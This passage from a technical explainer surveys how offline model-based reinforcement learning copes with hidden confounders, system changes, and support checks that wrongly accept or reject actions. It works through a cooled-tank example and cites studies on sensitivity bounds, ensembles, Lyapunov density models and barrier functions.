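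3. The weighted average is therefore highest if every temperature rise has weight Γ and every fall has weight 1/Γ.
4. Write Y⁺ for the size of a rise (zero if the temperature fell) and Y⁻ for the size of a fall (zero if it rose). Then E[Y | s, do(a)] ≤ Γ · E[Y⁺ | s, a] − (1/Γ) · E[Y⁻ | s, a].

In the tank's cluster, the rises add 10 × 15/200 = 0.75 °C to the average and the falls subtract 190 × 2/200 = 1.9 °C. The upper limit is therefore 0.75Γ − 1.9/Γ, which is above zero when Γ exceeds about 1.6. This bound then cannot rule out that the action heats the tank on average.

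The bound is loose because it allows every weight to take its worst value at once, although the weights must average one. Namkoong and colleagues use this extra condition to derive a tighter bound. With the tank's two possible outcomes, it becomes

(0.75Γ − 1.9) / (0.95 + 0.05Γ)

| Assumed Γ | Simple upper limit (°C) | Tighter upper limit (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.15 | −1.15 |
| 2 | +0.55 | −0.38 |
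| 5 | +3.37 | +1.54 |
| 76 | +57.0 | +11.6 |

The last row matches the real pump. Operators were 76 times as likely to choose 30% with the pump running as with it off, because (0.95/0.2) / (0.05/0.8) = 76. There the tighter limit equals the true answer, while the simple limit is an impossible 57 °C. But an analyst who assumed Γ was 2 and used the tighter limit would have concluded that the action cools the tank. The limit is only as good as the assumed Γ, which can't be estimated from the records. Namkoong and colleagues advise consulting experts, such as the doctors who made the decisions. In the tank's case, an operator might mention the pump, which would be more useful than any estimate of Γ.

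Namkoong and colleagues tested both bounds on simulated sepsis patients, for whom they could compute the true answer. They compared two policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the first step. A hidden variable linked to recovery influenced the simulated clinicians' first decision with a strength of Γ = 5. Using the tighter bound, they could conclude that antibiotics were better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, which includes the true value. They could reach the same conclusion with the simple bound only for Γ up to 1.75.

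In another simulation, of speech interventions for children with autism, a hidden influence of strength 2 made the worse of two treatments look better under the standard method. At Γ = 2, the tighter bound correctly showed that hidden influence alone could explain this apparent advantage.

Both tests let the hidden variable affect only one decision. If it affects all of them, the errors multiply. In an example from Namkoong and colleagues, a hidden coin flip alone determines the outcome, with heads giving the good one. At each step, people are somewhat more likely to choose action 1 if the coin came up heads, with Γ = 2. Among records with ten choices of action 1 in a row, heads is 2⁵ = 32 times as common as tails. Even with unlimited data, an analyst would conclude that always choosing action 1 gives the good outcome 97% of the time, although the true rate is 50%.

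A plant that makes a decision every hour has the same problem. If Γ is 1.1 at each of 24 hourly decisions, the simple method must allow for weights that are wrong by a factor of 1.1²⁴, or nearly 10. Namkoong and colleagues say that extending their tighter bound to even a few affected decisions would require new methods.

### Penalising disagreement between possible worlds

*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) builds this kind of doubt into training. It starts from the fact that different worlds can produce identical records. The 200 tank records, for example, fit two worlds equally well. In one, the tank has no second pump, a 30% opening causes a 15 °C rise in 5% of hours by chance, and imposing that opening gives −1.15 °C on average. In the other, the second pump exists and imposing the same opening gives +11.6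 °C.

Pace and colleagues use the term "delphic uncertainty" for the variation in predictions across worlds that fit the records. They prove that the total variance of a value estimate is the sum of three parts: the system's own randomness, uncertainty from limited data, and delphic uncertainty. Unlimited data would eliminate the second part but not the third. If the two tank worlds are equally likely, their predictions have a standard deviation of about 6.4 °C no matter how long the log is.

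Their method trains several models that each infer a hidden variable from the records in a different way. It then lowers each action's value by λ times the variance of the models' estimates. Disagreement within an ordinary ensemble would miss this variation because none of its models includes a hidden variable.

In a sepsis simulation, Pace and colleagues hid whether each patient had diabetes. Their estimate of delphic uncertainty did not shrink with more data, and it rose as diabetes influenced treatment more strongly. It was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment for which the hidden diabetes confounded the outcome.

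They also used records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays. They hid known variables, such as age and diagnoses, from the learning algorithms and used them only to score the resulting policies. The table compares conservative Q-learning with and without the penalty. Strength is the largest ratio between the probabilities of an action under two values of the hidden variable. This ratio is 76 for the tank's pump.

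| Hidden variable | Strength | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Surgical status | 3.2 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| All 14 variables | about 200 | 59.3 | 62.2 |

The penalty helped when the hidden influence was strong but made little difference when it was weak. With all 14 variables hidden, the penalty recovered about a third of the 8.9 points that conservative Q-learning had lost.

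These scores account only for the variables that Pace and colleagues hid on purpose. Doctors also act on information the hospital never recorded, and no test on these records can show how well the penalty handles that information. The method also samples only some of the worlds that fit the data, so a low penalty doesn't show that hidden causes are absent.

### When the system changes after the records end

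A hidden condition can also stay the same throughout the records and change afterwards. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, deliberately created such a case. They recorded 100 demonstrations in which a person used a robot arm to lift a bag of Skittles by its closed end. The opening was sealed from the inside, so nothing fell out. A policy trained to imitate these demonstrations then spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs with open bags, often losing most of the contents. Lifting by the closed end was common in the records and had never caused a spill there.

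Wear can have the same effect in a plant. Suppose that at 70 °C with the valve 50% open, heat production adds 4 °C an hour and cooling removes 5 °C, so the temperature falls by 1 °C an hour. Deposits then build up on the cooling surfaces (fouling) and reduce the cooling to 70% of its former strength, or 3.5 °C an hour, so the temperature rises by 0.5 °C an hour instead. The support score stays the same because it depends on the temperature, the valve opening and the old records, none of which has changed.

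A strict check might eventually react to the rising temperature. The log contains a 50% valve opening only between 67.5 and 72.5 °C (apart from a few extra points at the edges of the band), so if the valve stays at 50% and the temperature keeps rising at the same rate, the temperature leaves that range after five hours. But if the planner opens the valve by 2 percentage points for each extra degree, as the operators did, the combination of temperature and valve opening stays within the range of the logged data.

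Refitting the model to a growing log corrects the prediction slowly. If the log has 100 old hours at this setting, the average outcome is still a fall until 200 new hours have been added. The engineer can speed this up by giving recent records more weight or dropping the old ones, but this leaves less data to fit. Wang and colleagues note that keeping the model synchronised with the real equipment is emphasised in digital twins, which are models of one particular physical asset.

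Nakamura and colleagues also tested a latent safety filter on a robot handling a different object. The filter overrides an action if a learned dynamics model predicts that the action will lead to failure. Its training data had 1,300 runs, 150 of them demonstrations with spills, and every run used a red Skittles bag on a wooden table. For the test, they replayed a recorded movement known to cause a spill and let the filter intervene.

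Nothing spilled from green or purple Skittles bags, or from a red one on a black cloth, but Classic and Peanut M&M's did spill. With the Classic bag, the filter started to intervene before the spill but failed to prevent it. The M&M's bags were stiffer and more papery than the Skittles bags, and the sweets differed in weight.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder, the part of the model that compresses camera images, gave the different bags similar codes. The part that predicts movement was trained only on Skittles bags, so it could not be expected to work for bags that move differently. If they are right, a support check on those codes could accept an M&M's bag, while a check on colour would reject a green Skittles bag that the filter handles well. But they did not report a support score for this test, and the M&M's bags looked different, so a check might have caught them.

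### Monitoring prediction errors

An engineer can detect some of these failures by comparing each prediction with what happens next. A monitor calculates

error = observed change − predicted change

and raises an alarm if the errors become larger than they were in normal operation. In the fouled tank, the error is 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5 °C each hour.

A single error of 1.5 °C could be noise if normal errors have a standard deviation of 1 °C. But the average of four independent errors has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, so an average error of 1.5 °C over four hours is three standard deviations from zero. By then the tank has warmed by 2 °C instead of cooling by 4 °C, which is probably acceptable if it allows a slow change to be detected.

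The consequences are much worse with the hidden pump. The first time the planner imposes 30% with the pump off, the error is 15 − (−1.15) = 16.15 °C. The monitor detects it immediately, but the tank is already at 85 °C.

Monitoring the model's predictions while the operators were still choosing the valve setting would not have shown a persistent error either. The model predicts the average of their outcomes, so its errors average zero as long as they choose the setting in the same way. The average error changes only when the planner starts choosing the setting without regard to the pump.

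An alarm also doesn't identify the cause, since fouling, a faulty sensor and a hidden pump can all make the tank look hotter than predicted. The planner favours actions with overoptimistic predictions, which causes some errors even if nothing has changed, so a threshold based on prediction errors for the operators' actions can produce false alarms.

A cautious engineer might lower the valve from 50% towards 30% in small steps and stop if the errors grew. With the pump off, this would probably reveal the problem before the temperature rose far. But some of these steps fall in the gap in the log, so a tight support check would reject them while accepting a jump straight to 30%.

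## Unsupported actions that the check accepts

A missed detection occurs when a support check accepts an action that the behaviour policy would never choose in the current state. Some missed detections come from a crude score. For instance, the range test accepts a valve opening of 30% when the tank is at 80 °C because the log contains both values, though never together. Others come from errors in the dynamics model. Many checks for robots score the state that the model predicts, so they can accept an untried action if the model wrongly predicts a familiar state.

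### When the model ignores the action

In *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, Yu and colleagues studied this failure with a simulated vehicle that moves at a constant 1 metre per second and can only steer. An obstacle with a radius of 0.4 metres stands in the middle of the scene, and the model's input is an image of the scene from above. They trained the model on collision-free drives, some with expert steering and some with random steering.

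These records contain many positions near the obstacle, but rarely two very different steering commands from the same position. Close to the obstacle, only a few steering commands avoid a crash, and the training data excludes every drive that crashed. As a result, the model learned to predict that steering hardly matters near the obstacle.

In each 0.05-second step, an extra radian per second of steering turns the real vehicle by an extra 0.05 radians, however close the obstacle is. Yu and colleagues took recorded situations near the obstacle, altered the steering command, and measured how much the model's predicted internal state changed. The predicted state changed less than the one computed from the true next image, and the gap widened as the alteration grew. They call this control insensitivity.

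They then tested three support scores on the altered commands, with conformal thresholds that accept 90% of supported pairs:

- **Nearest neighbour.** This score is the distance from the predicted next state to the states the model predicts for the training records. On average it stayed below the threshold however much they altered the steering.
- **Ensemble disagreement.** This rose on average, but in some individual situations it fell as the steering moved further from the recorded command.
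- **Flow matching.** A neural network moves the predicted state step by step towards a standard normal distribution, and the score is high if it ends up far from the centre. This score responded most to the alterations, but it still accepted some dangerous commands.

The nearest-neighbour score fails here because it compares only predicted outcomes. If the model predicts nearly the same outcome for a turn into the obstacle as for a recorded turn away from it, both turns get nearly the same score.

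### A condition under which large errors pass

Yu and colleagues prove that this must happen under certain conditions. They compare a recorded action with another action at distance d in the same state. Within a radius r of the recorded action, the true next state changes by at least m per unit of d, while the predicted one changes by at most L, which is smaller than m. The model's error at the recorded action is ε₀. The recorded action's score is b below the threshold, and the score changes by at most K per unit change in the predicted state.

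The proof has two parts:

1. Moving a distance d changes the prediction by at most L · d, so it raises the score by at most K · L · d. The check therefore accepts the action if d is at most b/(K · L).
2. The true outcome moves by at least m · d and the prediction by at most L · d, and they start at most ε₀ apart. The error is therefore at least (m − L) · d − ε₀, which exceeds any chosen level E if d is greater than (E + ε₀)/(m − L).

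Together these give Proposition 1, which says that the check accepts every available action with

(E + ε₀)/(m − L) < d ≤ min{ r, b/(K · L) }

even though the model's error there is greater than E.

For example, suppose the cooled tank's check scores only the predicted temperature. The tank starts at 80 °C with the valve 65% open, the lowest opening that operators normally use at that temperature. Closing the valve by 10 points would make the next hour's temperature 2 °C higher, but the model predicts a difference of only 0.2 °C because its training data cover only a narrow range of openings at 80 °C. If distance is measured in steps of 10 points, then m = 2 and L = 0.2. Let ε₀ = 0.1, b = 0.5, K = 1 and r = 2, and count an error above E = 1 °C as large. The lower limit is 1.1/1.8 ≈ 0.61, and the upper limit is 2, the smaller of 2 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

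So the check accepts every action between about 0.61 and 2 units from the recorded one, although the model's error for these actions is above 1 °C. In the closing direction, these are the openings from 45% to just under 59%. At 45%, the tank ends the hour 4 °C hotter than it would at 65%, but the model predicts a difference of only 0.4 °C. The error is at least 3.5 °C, and the score is still at least 0.1 below the threshold.

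Greater accuracy on the recorded actions doesn't solve this. With ε₀ = 0, the lower limit falls from 0.61 to 0.56, so the proposition covers slightly more actions. A more responsive model does help. If L rises to 0.625 and nothing else changes, the two limits meet at 0.8, and the proposition no longer identifies any accepted action with a large error, though the check may still accept some.

Including the action in the score can also help. A check that compares valve openings directly, like the earlier nearest-neighbour check for the tank, would show that 45% is far from any opening operators use at 80 °C. In an extended version of the proposition, a score that can also rise by 1 per unit of change in the action has an upper limit of 0.5/(1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.42, which is below 0.61. But including the action brings back the problem of scaling, now between steering commands and camera images. The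 flow-matching network received the action as an input and still accepted some dangerous commands.

The proposition is about prediction error. An accepted action with a large error is a missed detection only if it also lies outside the support of the past data, and it may or may not be harmful.

### Why an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer

Ensemble disagreement has a related weakness. Write the prediction of ensemble member i as

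fᵢ = truth + B + δᵢ

where B is the bias that all members share and δᵢ is the member's own deviation. The average prediction is truth + B + δ̄, where δ̄ is the average deviation, so a member's distance from that average is

fᵢ − f̄ = δᵢ − δ̄

The shared bias B cancels out when the ensemble members' predictions are compared, so their disagreement is the same whether B is a tenth of a degree or ten degrees. Adding members gives a better estimate of how widely the individual deviations spread, but it doesn't reveal B.

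Ensemble members can share a bias because they learn from the same records. If the records contain almost no variation in steering near an obstacle, every member can learn that steering has little effect there. Ten models might then predict almost the same wrong outcome for a sharp turn, and the check would accept the turn as supported because the predictions agree.

In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, the ten ensemble members were likely to share a bias because they all learned to imitate the predictions of one trained dynamics model rather than the recorded outcomes. If that model ignored steering, a perfect imitation would ignore it too. In ensembles like MOReL's, each member learns from the recorded outcomes, so the members can differ more. These experiments may therefore understate how well such ensembles work.

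### Training the model to respond to the action

The proposed remedy changes how the dynamics model is trained. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the predicted state with respect to each part of the action, and let ‖J‖² be the sum of its squared entries, which measures how strongly the prediction responds. Training adds a penalty proportional to

max( g − ‖J‖², 0 )

averaged over well-supported records. The penalty disappears once the response reaches the target g. For the simulated vehicle, Yu and colleagues set g to 8 and applied the penalty only to the 30% of records with the closest neighbours, because a strong response where data is sparse can amplify errors.

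The penalty makes the model respond more strongly to actions. It is meant to give different actions different predictions, so that untried actions look unfamiliar. It can't make the predictions for untried actions correct, because the records don't contain their outcomes. In the driving test, however, the model's responses also moved closer to the true ones.

Yu and colleagues then used each support check to filter random steering commands. When the check rejected a command, the vehicle carried out the sampled alternative with the lowest score, even if that score was also above the threshold. They repeated the test on a four-legged robot that walked at 0.5 metres per second and could turn left, turn right or go straight. Its model learned from 60 minutes of collision-free remote control. The table shows the share of runs that stayed safe. Each simulation entry is based on 200 runs, and each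 robot entry on a reported 50.

| Support score | Simulation, ordinary model | Simulation, with penalty | Robot, ordinary model | Robot, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 60% | 80% | 24% | 38% |
| Flow matching | 91% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 38% | 44% | 15% | 75% |

Results were better with the penalty in all six comparisons, although some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. These include the ensemble's gain in simulation and flow matching's gain on the robot, from 45 safe runs to 50. The choice of score mattered more than the penalty in most cases. Flow matching with the ordinary model beat the nearest-neighbour score with the penalty in both settings. On the robot, the nearest-neighbour check rejected only 4% to 5% of commands with either model, and most runs failed.

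The ensemble's robot results call for some caution because they come from a filter that looks many steps ahead, while the robot filters using the other two scores checked one step at a time. The number of runs was also probably not 50, since 15% of 50 is 7.5.

A third test used a simulated robot arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The filter looked ahead to avoid states in which the check would reject every available action. Over 1,000 runs each, the system with the ordinary model failed in 11.8% of runs and left 1.3% unfinished, while the system with the penalty failed in 4.7% and left 5.3% unfinished. Part of the drop in failures therefore came from leaving more runs unfinished. But with a looser threshold, which accepts 95% of supported pairs instead of 90%, the system with the penalty failed in 8.5% of runs and left 0.7% unfinished, both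 lower than with the ordinary model. The filter also overrode fewer actions (10.0%, down from 15.4%).

The target g has to be chosen well. Raising it from 8 to 12 increased the failure rate to 12.8%, slightly higher than with no penalty. As with GORMPO's λ, comparing settings by failure rate required a simulator.

### How well the scores track the model's error

A support score is most useful to a planner if it is high where the model is wrong. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well several ensemble scores do this on simulated robots. They trained models on records from one policy and tested them on records from others. For a harder test, they trained policies without a penalty, selected those whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed their imagined steps in the true simulator. This test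 is closer to how a planner exploits a model's errors.

The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the model's squared error. A value of 1 means that ranking by score gives exactly the same order as ranking by error, and 0 means no relation.

| Score | HalfCheetah, other records | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other records | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
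| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest gap between two members (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

For HalfCheetah, the better scores became much less reliable when policies exploited the model. If score and error are jointly normal after a suitable rescaling, a rank correlation of 0.82 means that the larger of two errors has the higher score about 81% of the time. At a correlation of 0.61, this falls to about 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. Lu and colleagues concluded that detecting the errors that arise in practice needed further work.

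They also found that the successful scores follow model error more closely than they follow distance from the data, and can be low for state-action pairs far from any record. If the model is accurate at such a pair, accepting it does not harm the plan, although it still counts as a missed detection. If the ensemble members share a mistake, the low score is misleading.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested an ensemble of models for a four-legged robot, using the same kind of reward reduction as MOPO. Disagreement among the models ranked prediction errors better than the number of steps ahead did. But the errors were larger than the disagreement implied, even one step ahead, and the disagreement did not grow over a rollout as the errors did.

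The second problem is that the released software feeds all the members the same average prediction at every step of a rollout, which keeps their differences from accumulating. Suppose one member predicts no change and another predicts a rise of 0.2 per step. They are never more than 0.2 apart if both start each step from the average, but they are 4.8 apart after 24 steps if each continues from its own predictions. In the study, letting each member continue from its own predictions partly fixed the problem.

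A fixed threshold on a disagreement score becomes too lenient later in the rollout. To correct for this, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* multiplied the disagreement by a different factor for each number of steps ahead. With this correction, the expected share of the released model's errors fell within one standard deviation, but not within two, and results on episodes the model had never seen were mixed. The correction was therefore least reliable for larger errors, which matter most to a safety check.

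### How small errors add up over a sequence

A threshold that works for one step can be a poor fit for a long sequence. Suppose the check accepts each step of a supported course with probability 0.99, independently of the others. It then accepts all 100 steps of a course with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so it interrupts almost two thirds of supported courses. To accept 95% of them, it would have to accept each step with a probability of about 0.9995. A conformal threshold that strict about false alarms needs at least 1,999 calibration records, and because it is higher, it lets more unsupported actions through. Real steps are not independent. If the check either accepts a whole course or rejects all of it, the probability stays at 0.99.

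A long sequence also gives the check more chances to catch an unsupported course of action. If it missed each unsupported step independently with probability 0.9, it would miss 100 in a row only about three times in 100,000. But control insensitivity can cause the same mistake at every step, so an engineer can't rely on the sequence's length to expose the problem.

Prediction errors accumulate as well. Suppose each step adds a new error of 0.01 and multiplies the existing error by 1.1, because small differences in the state grow over time. After 50 steps, the total is

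0.01 × (1.1⁵⁰ − 1)/(1.1 − 1) ≈ 11.6

After 10 steps the total error is only 0.16, so a short test would give little warning. How the error grows depends heavily on the system. If each step multiplied the existing error by 0.9 instead, the total would never exceed 0.1.

The check usually scores predicted states, so by the end of a rollout it may be scoring a state that resembles past data while the real system would be in a different one. Training a model on its own rollouts can reduce this drift. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* compared this method with training only to predict the next step, holding out each of ten episodes in turn. Training on rollouts gave lower long-range error on every held-out episode, but higher one-step error on short stretches of data.

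A planner that observes the real state after every action also removes the accumulated error before it plans again. This doesn't help if the system is already in a state where every available action leads outside the data.

### Lyapunov density models

A support check that looks only one step ahead can lead a system into a state that lies inside the data but from which every way forward leaves it. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) compares this to a drone flying towards a tree. If the drone checks only whether its next step is clear, it flies straight on until it is too close to turn. Its last few positions are free of obstacles, but Kang calls them "irrecoverable" because a crash is already unavoidable.

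A Lyapunov density model is a function that takes account of the whole future course. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, combine a density model with the Lyapunov functions that control engineers use to prove that a system stays near a resting point. Let P(s, a) be the density of the records and f(s, a) the true next state, which they assume is fully determined by the state and action. A continuous function G is a Lyapunov density model if it meets two conditions for every pair:

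1. G(s, a) ≥ −ln P(s, a)
2. At the next state s′ = f(s, a), there is an action a′ with G(s′, a′) ≤ G(s, a).

Suppose the check accepts only pairs with G(s, a) ≤ −ln c. The first condition means that every accepted pair has a density of at least c. The second means that an accepted action always leads to a state with at least one action that also passes. The system can therefore stay in well-supported states forever, as long as the planner keeps choosing accepted actions.

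The least restrictive such function gives each pair the worst −ln P along the best possible future course. It can be computed by starting with G = −ln P and repeating the update

G(s, a) ← max{ −ln P(s, a), minₐ′ G(f(s, a), a′) }

until the values stop changing. Each repetition looks one step further ahead.

Kang and colleagues construct an example in which an ordinary density check fails even with perfect knowledge of the system and the data. Positions are whole numbers, each action moves the agent by a whole number of places, and moving right earns reward. The agent starts at 0, and its planner looks 10 steps ahead. The records have a density of 1/22 for each of these pairs:

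- moving one place left from each position from 0 to −9, and staying still at −10
- moving one place right from each position from 0 to 9

At position 10, the records split the same total density among 1,000 different actions, so each has a density of only 1/22,000.

With a threshold of 1/22, ten moves to the right from position 0 all pass the check and earn the most reward, so the planner moves right. The records for positions 1 to 9 contain only moves to the right, so the agent must then continue to position 10, where every action is rare. A planner that looked 11 steps ahead would avoid this, but it would fail the same way in a longer corridor.

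In the Lyapunov density model, the rare actions at position 10 have a value of ln 22,000 ≈ 10. The first update passes this value to the move right from position 9, and the second passes it to the move right from position 8. After ten updates, the move right from 0 also has this value. The move left from 0 keeps its value of ln 22 ≈ 3.1. The check now allows only the move left, which leads to position −10, where the agent can stay.

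In practice, engineers know neither P nor f, so Kang and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate the density and G from the records. They tested the method in simulations of a one-legged robot, a lunar lander and blood sugar control. In all three, a planner limited by G earned more reward than one limited by a density model, one limited by ensemble disagreement, or one with no limit. The comparison used the threshold that worked best for each method in these tests.

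Setting the threshold still involved a trade-off. When it was too loose, the one-legged robot exploited model errors and fell over. When it was too strict, the robot stayed within the data by standing still and did not complete the task.

The learned function can also be wrong outside the data, and Kang acknowledges that it can suffer from the same shift it is meant to prevent. No record corrects its values for untried actions, much as no update corrects values at edge-of-reach states. The method therefore adds a training term to counteract values that are too low for these actions.

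The guarantee also weakens if training discounts future densities, as the theoretical analysis allows. With a discount factor of 0.99, a density threshold of 0.05 guarantees a density of only about 0.0003 after 100 steps, even with no other error. Checking each new action renews the guarantee, and under some conditions no discount is needed. But the guarantee covers only density, so if the dense part of the records contains harmful behaviour, the system can stay there forever.

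### In-distribution barrier functions

Another way to keep a system among familiar states is to slow its approach to the edge of the data. A control barrier function B is positive or zero inside a chosen set of states and negative outside it. At every state, some available action must satisfy

dB/dt + αB ≥ 0

where dB/dt is the rate at which B changes and α is a positive constant. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of B in place of αB.) If α is 1 per second, B can fall by at most 0.5 per second when it equals 0.5, but by only 0.1 per second when it equals 0.1. The closer the system is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach, and at the edge B may not fall at all. A filter then replaces each proposed action with the closest one that satisfies the inequality.

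Barrier functions normally require a known system and a known safe set. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) describes how to learn one, B, from camera images and records of safe behaviour alone. Training encourages B to be positive at recorded states and negative at artificial "unsafe" states, and to satisfy the barrier inequality for recorded actions.

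To create the artificial states, the method first trains a model of which actions are likely in the records. It then picks actions that are unlikely under this model and uses the learned dynamics model to predict where they would lead one step later. Control insensitivity could undermine this step. If the dynamics model's predictions barely depend on the action, the artificial unsafe states will look almost the same as recorded safe ones, and training will push B in opposite directions at nearly the same point.

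The tests simulated a round robot in a room with an obstacle and a car in a corridor. The original controllers headed straight for a goal or drove straight ahead. The table gives the share of time spent in collision or, for the robot, outside the room. The density and ensemble filters had three thresholds each, and the table shows the best result.

| Filter | Robot in a room | Car in a corridor |
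|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 81.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 42.9% | 78.6% |
| Density of the action | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| Barrier function | 0.3% | 1.6% |

The barrier filter also changed the controller's actions less than the density filter did at these thresholds. On the measure that Castañeda and colleagues used, total intervention for the robot was 109 with the barrier filter and 189 with the density filter. For the car, it was 278 with the barrier filter and 751 with the density filter.

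The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other two filters. They searched 200 random actions and, if none passed, let the original action through unchanged, so a strict threshold could leave the system unprotected. This may explain part of the ensemble's poor result, and a shared bias among its members could explain some of the rest.

Castañeda and colleagues say their filter isn't guaranteed to keep the system inside the data, because training encourages the required conditions at only a limited number of points. The data must also exclude states from which failure is unavoidable, so removing recordings that end in a crash isn't enough if others stop just before one.

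Like a Lyapunov density model, the barrier function has no separate measure of harm. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) adds one by having the engineer specify which states count as failures. Its filter aims to keep the system in states from which it can, with high probability, avoid both failure and uncertain predictions for a set number of steps. As the system collects data, the model's predictions become certain for more states and the filter allows more actions. In two simulated tasks, the method reduced failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with existing methods. However, it measures uncertainty with an ensemble, so if the members share a bias, the filter could treat wrong predictions as certain.

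## Beneficial actions rejected because they are new

A support check that works as designed rejects every action outside the support, even one that would have worked better than anything in the records. This isn't a false alarm in the sense used so far, because the check is right that the action lies outside the support. The check rejects such actions because it uses distance from the data as a proxy for the model's error, but a model can be accurate far from any record.

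### Accurate predictions beyond the records

In MOReL, even a state-action pair that the model predicts accurately counts as unknown if nobody can guarantee that accuracy. Kidambi and colleagues say a guarantee is easier to obtain with enough data close to the pair, or with a good representation of the system, such as one based on physics.

Physics can help in the cooled tank. At 80 °C, the operators kept the valve between 65% and 75% open. Suppose the temperature rose by about 1 °C an hour at 65%, held steady at 70% and fell by about 1 °C an hour at 75%. Opening the valve to 85% at 80 °C would be 10 percentage points above the highest setting in the log, so the range and hull tests both reject it. The distance from this point to its tenth-nearest record is about 0.22, compared with a typical 0.01 for ordinary records.

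An engineer can still predict what 85% would do. In a heat balance, the hourly temperature change is the heating minus the cooling, and the cooling grows with the flow of coolant. If flow is proportional to the valve opening *v*, the records at 80 °C give

change = 14 − 0.2 × *v*

which predicts a fall of 3 °C an hour at 85%. If flow grows with the square of the opening instead, nearly the same records give

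change = 7 − *v*²/700

which predicts a fall of 3.3 °C. Between 65% and 75%, the two formulas differ by at most 0.04 °C, so the log can't show which is right. At 85%, they still differ by only 0.3 °C. King and Zeng's distance bound, for any two models that agree at 70% and change by at most 0.25 °C per point, would allow a difference of (0.25 + 0.25) × 15 = 7.5 °C. The heat balance rules out most of the models that this bound has to allow for.

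A model without this structure can do much worse. For example, a model that averages the nearest records would predict that the temperature falls by about 1 °C at 85%, because it fell by that much at 75%.

The heat balance is also unreliable if the coolant pump can't deliver more than it does with the valve at 78%. Opening the valve further then changes nothing, and the temperature falls by 1.6 °C an hour under the first formula. But the engineer can look up the pump's rated flow, which is evidence about 85% even if nobody has tried that setting.

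### Why the check rejects good actions

The safeguard rejects the action in this example because the operators never needed more than 75%, so the log has no data on wider openings. More records from the same operators wouldn't help. Only a trial, a simulator or knowledge of the physics can add information about an 85% opening.

A check can also reject an action because of something that has no effect on the outcome. Suppose the log has a third column for the humidity in the control room, which ranged from 40% to 60%, and today's humidity is 30%. With each variable divided by its range, the humidity alone puts every pair at least 0.5 away from every record, and 0.5 was the score of the dangerous pair in the earlier table, 80 °C with the valve 30% open. The check therefore rejects every valve setting, including the usual one. Dropping the humidity column solves the problem, but someone has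 to know that humidity doesn't matter.

Finally, the threshold may be too tight. Raising it to 0.25 would let the tank's planner use 85%, but it would also allow 80 °C with the valve 50% open, which scores about 0.24 and, by the first formula, heats the tank by 4 °C an hour. The two settings are about equally far from the records, so no threshold on this score can separate the one that cools the tank from the one that overheats it.

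Tight limits on adjustments to a data centre's cooling system can prevent most of the possible energy savings. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) used a model fitted to a year of operation to estimate how much energy small adjustments to the supply temperature and coolant flows would have saved. With a cap on the size of each adjustment, the estimate for 2023 was 82.1 MWh, nearly all of the roughly 85 MWh classed as excess in the study. Under the study's strictest review, the estimate fell 84% to 13.4 MWh.

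These are model estimates, and nobody tried the adjustments. The study puts the uncertainty at about 13 MWh if the model's average error of 0.026 MW always ran in one direction, but that figure covers only 500 hours of operation. Over a full year, the same error would come to about 228 MWh, more than the estimated saving. The comparison shows how much the limits reduce the predicted saving, but not how much energy the data centre would have saved.

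### Learning without a penalty for the unknown

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether methods should penalise unfamiliar actions at all. Many different models *m* of a system can fit the same records. A conservative method chooses the policy π that does best under the worst of them:

max over π of min over *m* of J(π, *m*)

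A Bayesian method gives each model a probability and chooses the policy with the best average:

max over π of E[ J(π, *m*) ]

The difference matters most if the policy can learn while it runs. A Bayesian policy chooses each action based on what has happened so far, so it can try an unfamiliar action and change course depending on the result.

Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two options, A and B, repeated over 100 turns. Option A pays out half the time. The records contain only A, so the models' predictions are similar for A and vary widely for B. If the penalty for this disagreement is large enough, the conservative agent chooses A on every turn, no matter what B pays. The Bayesian agent tries B for a while and then settles on the better option. It did much better than the conservative agent when B paid more than A, and slightly worse when B paid less.

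Suppose every payout rate for B is equally likely beforehand. An agent that always picks A gets 50 payouts on average, while one that tries B ten times and then commits to whichever option looks better gets about 60. If B never pays, the agent loses five payouts on average by trying it.

This argument holds only if bad trials do little harm. If trying B also carried a 1% chance of disaster, the expected gain of ten payouts would justify the trial only if the disaster were less bad than losing about 1,000 payouts. A wrong valve setting can destroy a tank, and the agent then can't use the remaining turns to apply what it learned.

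Ni and colleagues built NEUBAY to apply the idea to robots. It trains 100 dynamics models and picks one at random for each rollout. The policy isn't given the model's identity, so it has to infer which model is in use from what happens during the rollout. Rollouts often last 64 to 512 steps, far longer than usual.

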